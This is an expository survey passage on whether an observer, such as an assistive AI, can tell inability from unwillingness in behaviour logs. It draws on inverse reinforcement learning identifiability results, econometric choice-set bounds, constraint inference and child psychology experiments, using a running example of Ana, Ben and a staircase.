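*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce the same record but in which a person would prefer different actions. It proves that any procedure relying only on the record will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. The same proof works for ability. Suppose a program reads the log and answers "can climb" with probability *q*. Because the logs are identical, *q* is the same for Ana, who can climb, and Ben, who can't. The program is right about Ana with probability *q* and about Ben with probability 1 − *q*. These probabilities sum to 1, so they cannot both exceed one half, the accuracy of a coin toss.

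Ability is still easier to infer than reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the complete policy, which in Ana's case includes climbing the stairs to escape a fire. That climb shows she can use the stairs, but even repeated climbs wouldn't show whether she is a rational person who wanted to go up or an anti-rational person who did not. An AI with an ordinary log fails to learn Ana's ability because the log covers too few situations. A log covering every situation would reveal her ability but still leave her reward unknown.

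Inability is harder to establish, because someone who would not climb in any situation might be able to climb but unwilling, whatever the incentive. This distinction hardly matters when deciding about a lift.

### Twenty trips without the stairs

The people in the examples so far always make the same choice. Real people's choices vary, and an AI can learn from that variation. A Boltzmann-rational person who can climb stairs will take them now and then, even if she prefers the ramp. A long run of trips without the stairs is therefore some evidence that she can't climb them.

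Let *g* be how much less the stairs are worth to her than the ramp, and let *β* be the rationality parameter. If she can use both, then on each trip

*P*(stairs) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*βg*))

With *β* = 1 and *g* = 3, she takes the stairs on 4.7% of trips. The probability that she makes 20 trips without once taking them is 0.953²⁰, or about 0.38. Someone who cannot climb makes 20 such trips with probability 1. If the AI starts out thinking that ability and inability are equally likely, the probability of inability after 20 trips is

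1 / (1 + 0.38) = 0.73

That is moderate evidence, and it depends on several assumptions. One is the starting probability of inability. If nine visitors in ten can climb, the same 20 trips raise that probability from 0.10 to only 0.23. Another assumption is that Ana makes a new choice on each trip. If she chose the ramp on her first day and has followed her habit ever since, the 20 trips contain only one choice, and the probability of inability rises from 0.50 to 0.51.

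The size of *g* matters most. The next table keeps *β* at 1 and starts from even odds.

| How much less the stairs are worth | Chance of stairs per trip | Probability of inability after 20 trips without stairs | After 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.53 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.50 | 0.51 |

An AI that does not know what Ana wants does not know which row applies. Suppose it considers every value of *g* from 0 to 10 equally likely. After 20 trips, it should put the probability of inability at 0.61. If it allows values up to 100, the probability is 0.51, and 1,000 trips raise it only to 0.52. More trips help slowly because large values of *g* are hard to rule out. Each tenfold increase in the number of trips rules out only about another 2.3 units of *g*. As the range of possible values grows, the effect of the trips on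 the probability of inability approaches zero.

Inability is strictly identifiable under these assumptions. For any fixed *g*, an able person who chose in this way would eventually take the stairs, so an endless run of ramp trips would rule out ability. But no single number of trips is enough for every *g*, and the conclusion depends on people sometimes choosing what they don't prefer. If Ana always takes the route she prefers, even an endless log is consistent with both explanations.

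### What makes the unknowns identifiable again

Researchers have found several conditions under which behavior does reveal rewards. In each case, the observer must already know something else about the person.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. It counts the unknowns in a standard model, which cover the person's rewards, their beliefs about where actions lead and how heavily they discount the future. With three situations and two actions, there are 22 unknowns, but the policy supplies only three numbers. The survey takes the feasible actions as given, so the count does not include uncertainty about which actions the person can perform.

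The most useful thing to know is how rational the person is. In a single choice with no later consequences, an AI that knows *β* is 1 and sees Ana take the stairs 4.7% of the time can calculate that they are worth 3 less to her. Longer sequences are harder, because Ana may choose the ramp for its own sake or for what she can do later in room A. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give all the reward functions that fit a known policy of this kind:

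*f*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* × the expected value of *v*(*s′*)

Here *f* is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, *λ* is 1/*β*, *γ* is the discount on the future, and *s′* is the next state. The function *v* gives the overall value of each state. The observer can choose *v* freely, and every choice gives a different reward function that produces exactly the same behavior.

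Cao and colleagues then prove that a second environment can remove this freedom. If an observer sees people with the same rewards act in two environments where actions lead to sufficiently different places, or with two different discount rates, the rewards are identifiable up to a constant. Adding a constant to every reward changes no choices, so behavior cannot reveal the constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a condition that researchers can check to tell whether a given set of environments differs enough.

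In the building, a second environment might be a wing where the stairs lead to a copy of room A and the ramp leads to a copy of room B. If Ana takes the stairs there, the room mattered to her. If she still takes the ramp, the room is not the reason, and she either dislikes the stairs or cannot climb them. The experiment separates her feelings about the room from any problem with the stairs, but it may not separate unwillingness from inability.

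The theorem does not address that last distinction because it assumes that people take every available action with some positive probability. The assumption also lets the observer learn where each action leads by watching it often enough. Ben never takes the stairs, so the assumption fails. If an AI used the formula anyway, it would take the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, and Ben's inability would appear as an infinitely strong dislike of taking the stairs.

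Inability also hides what a person wants. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, besides the freedom in *v*, an observer cannot identify rewards for events that the person's behavior never produces. Ben never gets to room B, so an AI could assign any value to him being in that room and still predict his trips perfectly.

An observer who can design the environments can learn even more. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that if the observer can change where every action leads, a few experiments are enough to learn the reward as fully as theory allows. But this method, like that of Cao and colleagues, works only if the observer knows how the person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that without this knowledge, seeing the person in more environments might not help, because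 an unknown planner could behave in any way in each new one.

Behavior may not reveal what an agent wants even when the only unknown fact about its planning is its discount rate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines this case with simulated experts. In a small test problem with two experts, each combination of discount rates the researchers tried had a reward function that reproduced the behavior. About 40% of these reward functions led to large errors on new tasks.

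The rationality parameter causes a similar problem, because behavior depends only on the product of *β* and *g*. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies this in two-player games and notes that a careful player with little at stake looks exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake. An observer who knows the overall scale of the rewards can identify both the rewards and the degree of rationality, provided that the players do not choose completely at random and their choices are informative enough about each feature of the game. If the observer assumes twice the true scale, the estimate of how randomly people choose also doubles, but the relative importance of different rewards comes out right.

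If the stairs are still worth 3 less than the ramp and *β* is 0.5, an able person takes the stairs fairly often, so 20 trips without them raise the probability of inability to 0.98. If *β* is 2, the probability after the same 20 trips is 0.51. Even an AI that knew exactly how much Ana disliked the stairs could therefore be almost certain that she couldn't climb them or have almost no idea, depending on how consistent it thought she was.

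An observer who knows the reward can sometimes use it to learn something else. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, economists could estimate their beliefs about how serve direction affects the chance of winning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent that wants to cure a patient chooses between two treatments. An experimenter varies the probability that each will work, and the point at which the agent switches reveals how effective it thinks they are. If an AI knew that Ben badly wanted to be in room B and acted sensibly to get there, it could learn about his ability in a similar way.

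Without such knowledge, an AI can at least avoid choosing one explanation arbitrarily. When behavior does not identify the rewards, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) computes the whole set of rewards that fit the behavior. An AI could likewise report that Ben's empowerment is either 0 bits or 1 bit.

### Learning how people plan

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids with rewards or penalties on some squares. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged risks. Half of the 12 kinds also chose with random noise. A neural network learned to imitate the demonstrators' planning, and the researchers then inferred the rewards by working backward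 through the network. They scored the inferred rewards by how much of the maximum possible reward an AI would collect if it acted on them.

Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to add an assumption, and they tested two. In the first version, the network initially learned from 7,000 tasks with known true rewards. An AI acting on the rewards this network inferred earned 89.5% of the maximum on average. In the second version, the network had no access to the demonstrators' true rewards. It started as a near-optimal planner and then adjusted to fit their behavior, and the AI earned 86.4%. The AI earned 67.0% when the network treated every demonstrator as perfectly rational, and 79.7% when it treated them as Boltzmann-rational.

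Without the near-optimal starting point, the score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version was better at predicting what demonstrators would do in new grids. For the demonstrator that planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near-optimal. It had found a planner and a set of rewards that together fit the behavior well, but the rewards were almost useless as a guide to what the demonstrator wanted. An engineer who chose between the two versions by their predictions would therefore have picked the one with the less accurate rewards.

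These were simulations on simple grids, and the demonstrators could all make the same moves. The experiment still shows how much a modest assumption can achieve. To learn about ability in this way, an AI would need some situations in which it already knows what people want. For learning whether people can use stairs, a fire alarm would be such a situation, since almost everyone wants to get out. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends the same approach for learning rewards, using behavior on tasks where researchers know or can label the reward.

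### People infer motives all the time

A natural objection is that people work out each other's wants and abilities every day, and often agree, so a theorem that implies this is impossible must be wrong or irrelevant.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must be using assumptions that they did not get from observing behavior. These "normative assumptions" concern which wants are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. For example, when we see someone miss a train, we assume they wanted to catch it and don't consider that they may have wanted to miss it and planned perfectly.

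The reply is convincing, but it also limits what the theorem means in practice. In a later essay, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) rejects the idea that the result is a form of radical skepticism. In his optimistic scenario, an AI needs only a few labeled examples, which tell it, for instance, that a certain bias is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational. It could then make sense of psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, and learn the rest from them. In his pessimistic scenario, wants and biases are so entangled in the brain that a few examples are not enough. The AI would treat a psychology paper as just another human action, and learn to predict such papers without learning what they mean.

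Evidence about how a person reasons can sometimes replace assumptions about their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call fits both explanations, even though the two wants are opposites. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure and understood what its parts meant could see whether she was judging her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence.

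Assumptions about ability are easier to check than assumptions about wants, because people who disagree about whether Ben can climb usually agree about what would prove it. A doctor can examine Ben's legs, but nobody can yet examine a person's wants in the same way. Armstrong argues that being swayed by an irrelevant number is formally very close to having a taste for something, and no examination of the person would settle which it is.

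## Estimating feasible options from records of past choices

Economists have long faced a version of this problem when they try to learn what people value from records of what they chose. The standard method assumes that the economist knows each person's choice set, meaning the options available to that person, but often nobody recorded it. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) mentions data on students that omit the colleges that admitted them, and data on English hospital patients that omit the hospitals their doctors offered.

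Economists also leave an option out of the choice set if the person never noticed it. A shopper who has never heard of a particular computer can't choose it, whatever its price. An assistive AI would have to distinguish people who haven't noticed an option from people who are unable to take it, because a sign would help a visitor who had overlooked the stairs but not Ben.

### Two explanations of one log

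Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes two extreme explanations of any recorded choice. The person may have been able to choose any option and picked the one they liked best, so the choice reveals what they prefer. Or the option they took may have been the only one available, so the choice reveals nothing about their preferences.

Suppose 100 people visit the building, and 70 take the ramp to room A while 30 take the stairs to room B. If all 100 can climb, then 70 prefer room A, and nobody needs a lift to reach the room they want. If the 70 can't climb, all of them may have wanted room B, in which case a lift would help them all. Any mixture of these two explanations fits the log equally well.

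Molinari concludes that researchers must either collect richer data or add assumptions. She also warns that they often choose an assumption because it yields a single answer, when neither the data nor the theory supports it.

### Exclusion restrictions

The most useful kind of assumption is an exclusion restriction, under which some factor changes what a person can do but not what they want, or the reverse. For example, a handrail on the stairs might affect only whether people can go up, and an exhibition upstairs in room B might affect only whether they want to.

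Suppose 30% of visitors take the stairs on ordinary days and 45% during an exhibition. If the same people come on both kinds of day, at least 15% of visitors can climb the stairs but normally choose the ramp. A more popular exhibition would reveal more of them. If an exhibition drew everyone who could climb the stairs to it, and 60% of visitors took them, the AI could conclude that the other 40% can't climb.

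Econometricians call this last requirement large support, meaning that the factor must vary enough to push people's wants to an extreme. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove a version of it for subsidies. As the subsidy on a product grows without limit, the share of people who buy it approaches the share who had it in their choice set. The proof requires that a large enough subsidy would make almost everyone want the product. Real subsidies and exhibitions rarely have that strong an effect, so in practice the log gives a lower limit on how many people are able.

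Even a perfect exhibition would not reveal what the 40% who can't climb want on an ordinary day. On ordinary days, 30 of the 60 visitors who can climb go up. If wants and abilities were unrelated, half of those who can't climb would want to go up too, and a lift would take 20 more people to room B. Without that assumption, the number could be anything from 0 to 40. The assumption is doubtful here, because people who have never been able to reach room B may have arranged their lives around room A.

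Molinari describes two recent methods that combine exclusion restrictions with large support. One, by Abaluck and Adams, uses a symmetry predicted by standard theory. If shoppers consider every product, a rise in the price of tea should change coffee sales by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes tea sales. Asymmetry therefore suggests that some shoppers did not consider every product.

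Bhattacharya and Martin object that the test depends on how people value money. They construct a market in which everyone considers every product, but a leftover dollar is worth more to people who buy one particular product. If it is worth twice as much to them, one of the two price effects is twice the other. They also show that the symmetry can hold when people overlook products.

An exclusion restriction can be wrong even if nothing in the log shows it. For example, crowds at the exhibition might make the stairs harder to use. A broken leg stops someone climbing and may also make them less keen to go out. An AI that assumed the injury changed only their ability would attribute all their missed visits to the stairs.

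### Bounds from a weaker assumption

Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each person had at least some minimum number of options. They make no assumption about which options these were or how they relate to the person's tastes. An assumption this weak doesn't yield a single answer, so they work out which answers it rules out.

Suppose the building has a third room, C, and everyone can reach at least two of the three. The log shows 70% of visitors in room A, 20% in room B and 10% in room C. A visitor who likes room A least will never be there, because they can always reach a room they like better. So at most 30% of visitors rank room A last.

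By the same reasoning, if there are *n* options and everyone has at least *m* of them, each person will choose one of their *n* − *m* + 1 favorites. So for any group of options, the share of people who choose from the group can't exceed the share who have at least one of their *n* − *m* + 1 favorites in it. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these inequalities together capture everything that can be learned from the data.

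In the example, this tells us little. If everyone could reach all three rooms, we would know that 70% like room A best. Under the weaker assumption, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If some people may have only one option, as Ben does, the inequalities rule out nothing. An AI could still learn something by assuming a limit on how often this happens. For example, if each visitor has at most a 20% chance of being limited to one room, at most 37.5% of visitors rank room A last.

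The bounds become more informative when prices vary and the economist has a theory of how people respond to prices. Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to 111,890 American households that bought car insurance between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible, the part of any damage it would pay itself, from five amounts between $100 and $1,000. The researchers knew the prices each household faced and used claims to estimate its chance of an accident. They assumed that households weigh risks consistently and that each chose from at least three of the five deductibles.

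They found that at least 76% of households must have chosen from fewer than five options. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the number of options a household had was unrelated to its attitude to risk.

Part of the evidence is that 15.2% of households chose a $200 deductible, more than chose $100 and $250 combined, although almost no household should have wanted it. Moving from $100 to $200 lowered the premium by exactly as much as moving from $200 to $250. A household that would accept $100 of extra risk for that saving should accept another $50 for the same saving and choose $250, while one that would not should usually stay at $100. Barseghyan and colleagues can explain the choice of $200 by assuming that many households never considered one of the better deductibles, perhaps because the sales agent did not quote it.

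The results also changed the estimates of risk aversion. To avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, the average household would pay between $62 and $307 more than the expected loss. An earlier study of Israeli drivers, which assumed that everyone considered every deductible, estimated $267. A model in which options drop out of consideration at random gave $115 to $117 for the American households. Much apparent risk aversion could therefore be due to a shortage of options, but the range of $62 to $307 is too wide to confirm this.

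The method's main weakness for inferring ability is its assumption that people choose consistently. A household that picked the $200 deductible because it liked round numbers or miscalculated is treated as having lacked a better option. Likewise, if Ana wanted to visit room B and took the ramp out of habit, an AI using this method would infer that she couldn't climb. The results also depend on how much randomness the model allows. Once random variation in how households valued each deductible reached half the typical price gap between neighboring deductibles, the data no longer ruled out that every household was indifferent to risk.

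The 76% also describes a population. An AI could use such a figure to decide how many lifts a city needs, but not to determine whether Ben needs one.

### Measuring welfare without separating the two

Some decisions may not require the distinction. Bhattacharya and Martin (November 2026) prove that an economist can work out how much a tax hurts consumers without first finding out which products they considered, provided that the tax doesn't change which products they consider.

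They measure harm as the payment that would make a consumer as well off as before, and illustrate it with the end of American tax credits for clean vehicles. In a simplified version, a buyer can keep their old car, buy a car that was not subsidized, or buy one of two cars whose prices have risen, one by $3,750 and the other by $7,500. The question is whether $5,000 would make up for the change.

To find out, Bhattacharya and Martin construct an imaginary budget. For each option, it gives the buyer the larger of the amount they would have had left before the change and the amount they would have left now, including the $5,000. The amount after the change is larger for the first three options, and the amount before is larger for the car that went up by $7,500. A buyer who picks one of the first three on this budget is at least as well off as before, so $5,000 is enough, but a buyer who picks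 the fourth needs more.

The test works for any list of cars the buyer might have considered, as long as the list stays the same. The economist needs to know only the share of buyers who would choose each option at the imaginary prices and incomes. Price variation in past data may reveal these shares.

Bhattacharya and Martin explain the result by showing that an economist can always redescribe a missing option as an extremely unattractive one. A consumer described this way makes the same choices and needs the same compensation. If the building began to charge for the ramp, Ben would pay every time, and so would someone who could climb but hated stairs enough. Each would need a refund of the full charge. An AI deciding whether to introduce the charge would not have to know whether a person was unable to climb the stairs or just hated them.

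A lift is different because it changes what people can choose. Bhattacharya and Martin extend their theorem to cover added and removed options, and the two cases need different data. An economist can use records from before the change to find out what people would lose if the building closed a room they use. To find out what they would gain from a new option, the economist needs records from after it arrived, since people's earlier choices don't show how attractive they would find an option they couldn't consider. An AI trying to widen people's options therefore needs to tell inability from unwillingness when it considers adding one.

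The measure also bases an option's value on what people would pay for it. If Ben doesn't want to see room B, he would pay nothing for a lift, even though it would raise his empowerment from 0 bits to 1.

Small changes in choice sets can also hide large harms. Suppose higher prices cause some buyers to stop considering certain cars, perhaps because they filter search results by price. If this happens to at most 10% of buyers, at least 90% would need no more than $7,500, the largest price rise, to compensate them. But the average loss has no upper limit, because sales would be the same whether the buyers who lost an option valued it a little or enormously.

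### Finding constraints when the reward is known

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) takes the reward as given and infers constraints, which are moves a person or machine must avoid. Constraints include both impossible and forbidden moves, and the method does not distinguish between them. In the paper's example, a car may stay below 100 km/h because of the speed limit and below a certain acceleration because of its engine.

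It begins with a model of how someone would behave without constraints. Better routes are more likely, as with a Boltzmann-rational person:

*P*(route) = exp[*R*(route)] / *Z*(*C*)

Here *R* is the total reward of a route, *C* is a set of constraints, and *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp[*R*] over the routes that *C* allows. Adding a constraint removes routes from the sum, so *Z* gets smaller and every remaining route becomes more likely. The best explanation of the observed routes is therefore the constraint that removes the most probability without removing any route that someone took.

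As in the earlier example of 20 trips without the stairs, the constraint "no stairs" explains more the more often Ana would take the stairs if she could. If she would rarely take them, the constraint explains almost nothing.

The method needs a limit on how many constraints it infers, because treating everything nobody did as impossible always fits the record best. Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set amount. They tested this on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated journeys. The constraints it found were real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that hardly any journey would have included anyway because the goal was in the bottom right corner.

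In the case of Ana and Ben, for example, if Ben has little interest in room B, that explains why he avoids the stairs, so the method still lists them as an option for him. The method detects inabilities that hinder what a person wants now, but misses those that would matter only if their wants changed. This could be acceptable for an AI that fulfills present wishes, but both kinds of inability reduce empowerment.

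In a second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry first inferred the reward, meaning the kind of route people liked, from recordings of them crossing the room without the obstacle. They then used the volunteers' detours to locate the obstacle. The method found it but marked only some of the blocked squares, along with three clear ones.

An assistive AI could borrow the idea of recording behavior before and after a change. If Ben went up to room B every morning until March and has not been there since, his old habit is evidence of what he wants, and the sudden stop suggests an obstacle. But this inference assumes that his wants stayed the same, which is an exclusion restriction. The log would look the same if he stopped going because a friend moved out of room B in March.

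Other people's behavior can also help. If a colleague regularly goes upstairs to fetch things for Ben, the colleague may know something that Ben's own movements don't reveal. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, a paper from October 2026, infers a robot's limits from how its partner compensates for them. It too starts with a known goal. Without one, an AI could mistake a favor for a sign of inability, since Ana's colleagues might also bring things down for her.

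### How a limit hides the strength of a want

Although knowing the reward helps to reveal the constraints, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that knowing the constraints often doesn't reveal the reward. The paper gives an example with two actions, which we can adapt to the building.

A visitor with a bad knee can climb the stairs on at most three days in four. Climbing is worth 2 to her and staying down is worth 0, and she is Boltzmann-rational with *β* = 1. She would climb on 88% of days without the limit, so she climbs on the full 75% that her knee allows.

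An observer who doesn't know about the knee will use the usual formula, in which the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds:

log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

So the observer concludes that going up is worth only 1.10 more to her, a little over half the true value. An observer who knows about the knee can avoid this mistake but still can't determine the true value. She would go up on exactly 75% of days if the difference were 1.10, and also if it were 2 or 20, because her knee would keep her from going up more often. The second observer can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10.

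A constraint is active when it holds a person exactly at the limit, as the knee does here. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the problem is general, because each active constraint adds a direction in which the observer can increase the reward without changing the behavior. Constraints that the person never reaches don't have this effect. Ben's inability is the extreme case. His limit is zero days in four, which hides how much he wants to see room B.

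The missing information matters once an AI removes the limit. Suppose a lift makes room B available every day. The first observer will predict that the visitor still goes up on 75% of days, but she will go up on 88%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a reward inferred under one set of constraints is sure to predict correctly under all others, and under small changes in where actions lead, only if the observer has recovered it completely, apart from a constant. An engineer can sometimes achieve this by assuming that the reward depends on a few known features, but not if the constraint limits one of those features.

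An AI that has only Ben's log has neither his reward nor his constraints. Scobee and Sastry can learn about constraints because they already have the reward, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can fail to learn the reward even when they have the constraints.

### What happens when the robot assumes the wrong choice set

Many robots that learn from people guess what a person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, tested how much harm a wrong guess does. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger one. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

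The experiments used four simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best route available to them, and the robot inferred how the person felt about lava and long journeys. The researchers gave the person one set of possible routes and had the robot assume a different set. They measured regret, defined as the reward lost compared with a robot that made the same inference with the correct set. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake.

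| Routes the robot thinks the person had | Best route of all | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Available to the person | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and some extra | Available to the person | −0.04 |
| Some real ones and some extra | Available to the person | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and some extra | Not available to the person | 0.228 |
| Some real ones and some extra | Not available to the person | 2.059 |

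When the person could take the best route, the mistakes did little harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the errors cancel if the person would show the same route with either set of options and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, because most wrong beliefs did not change what the robot later did.

The average in the last row is high because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. Freedman and colleagues show how such a case can arise. The person has only two routes, both long and covered in lava, and picks the slightly less bad one. The robot doesn't know about the other bad route, but believes that the person could have taken several shorter and safer ones. The chosen route is the worst of those the robot considers, so it concludes that the person likes lava and long journeys,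 when in fact they dislike both.

This happens only when the robot both assumes the person has good options they lack and overlooks the bad options they avoided. In the fourth row, it makes only the first mistake, so it still recognizes that the person avoided something worse.

Another test used a more realistic mistake. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square marked "goal", as people might, while the robot treated that square as one feature among several. Their sets of routes differed by just one route, which avoided the lava without ending at the goal, yet this difference produced a regret of 0.666.

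Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err toward assuming a large choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one, and support this with a proof about a person who always gives the best demonstration they can. The robot keeps a possible reward only if no demonstration in the assumed set scores higher under it than the one the person gave. If the set includes demonstrations the person couldn't give, fewer rewards pass this test, and the true one may fail because one of those demonstrations scores higher. If the set only leaves out demonstrations the person could have given, more rewards pass, always including the true one. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person becomes certain of a wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing.

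The two recommendations both help the robot account for bad options. Jonnavittula and Losey fill their small set with alternatives that are similar to the demonstration or simpler, such as noisier versions of the same movement. These tend to be worse than what the person did, so the robot can still learn what the person avoided. Freedman and colleagues want a large set partly so that the robot is less likely to overlook the person's bad options. They disagree about whether to include better options that the person may not have had. In the randomized trials, including them did harm only when the person could not take the best route. Someone who needs an assistive robot will often be unable to take it, which favors the smaller set.

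Both papers use the choice set to learn what the person wants. A robot trying to learn what the person can do can't simply choose the safer assumption about the choice set, because the choice set is what it is trying to learn. If it assumed that Ana could do only what she had already done or something simpler, it would order her a lift.

The AI also can't wait for a person to demonstrate everything she can do. Jonnavittula and Losey consider someone who can either tilt a coffee cup or turn it over completely. If she is Boltzmann-rational with *β* = 5, and tilting the cup is worth 1 while turning it over is worth 0, they calculate that the probability of her turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

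## Experiments on how people judge whether others cannot or will not

People judge what others can do without first seeing them do it. *Not so innocent* (Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2013) asks us to imagine a neighbor, Sally, who sees a child in a grocery store try and fail to get something down from a high shelf, and does nothing to help. We would probably blame her less if she were 4 feet 11 inches tall than if she were a college basketball player. Her behavior is the same in both cases, but helping would have been much harder for her if she were short.

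### Rewards minus costs

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) present a formal model of this kind of judgment in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*. They propose that people, from early childhood, expect others to weigh the rewards of acting against the costs, and use this expectation to explain what others do. The model describes people's beliefs about how others choose, which, like everyday beliefs about physics, can be useful even if they are too simple.

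In the model, the utility *U* of a plan is the reward *R* of the situation it leads to, minus the cost *C* of each action along the way:

*U* = *R* − Σ *C*

The model treats people as Boltzmann-rational, with a noise level *κ* equal to 1/*β*:

*P*(plan) ∝ exp(*U* / *κ*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". An observer reverses it with Bayes' rule:

*P*(*C*, *R* | actions) ∝ *P*(actions | *C*, *R*) × *P*(*C*, *R*)

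The last factor is what the observer believed about costs and rewards beforehand.

People differ in how hard they find an action, such as walking, and in how much they like a reward, such as a cookie. But a long walk is harder than a short one for anyone, and two cookies are usually better than one. An observer who accounts for what people have in common can attribute the remaining differences to the individual.

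Suppose the effort of fetching a toy is 1 for a strong person and 10 for a weak person. This example leaves out the noise, so each of them fetches the toy if and only if it is worth more to them than the effort. If the strong person doesn't fetch it, it must be worth less than 1 to them, but if the weak person doesn't, we learn only that it is worth less than 10. The table shows what an observer would conclude who starts out believing that any reward from 0 to 20 is equally likely, which gives an average of 10.

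| Person | Average reward if they fetch the toy | Average reward if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (cost 1) | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Weak (cost 10) | 15 | 5 |

Refusing an easy task therefore reveals much more about what someone wants than refusing a hard one. Doing a task reveals more when the task is hard. The weak person's trip raises the observer's estimate by half, while the strong person's trip barely changes it.

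Suppose the observer doesn't know whether the person who left the toy is strong or weak, and starts with even odds. A strong person would leave it with probability 0.05 and a weak person with probability 0.5, so the probability that this person is weak rises to 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. If the observer knows that the toy is worth 5 to this person, the probability rises to 1, because a strong person would have fetched it. (It is 0.98 with some noise in the choice, at *κ* = 1.) If the observer knows that the toy is worth only 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5, because neither a strong nor a weak person would have fetched it.

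The proof that any reward fits any behavior still applies to the calculus. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the same behavior can fit several combinations of costs and rewards. For example, someone may climb because they enjoy climbing, rather than for the outcome. They suppose that people normally assume actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and look for another explanation only when that assumption fails to explain the behavior.

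### Children who know what a puppet likes

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, tested 96 five- and six-year-olds in four studies. In one study, children learned that a puppet called Ernie could climb a short box easily but found a tall box tiring. Ernie took a banana over a slice of watermelon when both were on the short box, but took the watermelon when the banana was on the tall box. Although he had chosen each treat once, 12 of 16 children said he liked the banana more. In a control version, the treats lay on the table beside the boxes, so neither was harder to get, and only 7 of 16 children gave the corresponding answer.

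Another of the studies closely resembles the case of Ana and Ben. The experimenter told children that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of the two could climb the tall box. Each puppet took the cookie when both treats were on the short box, and took the cracker when the cookie was on the tall box and the cracker on the short one. The puppets therefore behaved identically, and neither ever tried the tall box. When the experimenter asked which puppet couldn't climb, 12 of 16 children chose Cookie Monster. In a second version, Grover had the favorite, and 13 of 16 children chose him.

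The children's answer makes sense. Cookie Monster had given up a treat he wanted, which suggests that the climb was too hard for him. Grover had given up nothing he cared about, so his choices don't show whether he can climb. The children could conclude that Grover was the one who could climb because they knew that one of the two puppets could. Without that information, his ability would be unknown, as Ana's is.

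If all 32 children had been guessing, 25 or more would have answered correctly only about once in a thousand times. However, the correct answer in both versions was the puppet with a favorite treat, so a child who picked the puppet with the more memorable tastes would also have been right.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that the children always knew either the costs or the rewards. The studies don't show whether children can infer both at once, as an AI with only a log of behavior would have to.

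Young children can also take ignorance into account. The 2016 review describes an experiment in which two puppets each chose one unfamiliar fruit over another, and one of them said "yuck" after tasting it. Four-year-olds correctly identified that puppet as the one who had never seen the fruits before. This ability matters because people may avoid room B because they are wrong about what is in it, even if they can get there and don't dislike it.

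### Two puppets who refuse to help

The 2013 experiments tested whether toddlers judge a refusal by how hard it would have been to help. One puppet made a toy play music by pressing its button once, while another needed six to eight attempts. Sixteen toddlers, most of them under two, then chose a puppet to play with, and 15 chose the more competent one.

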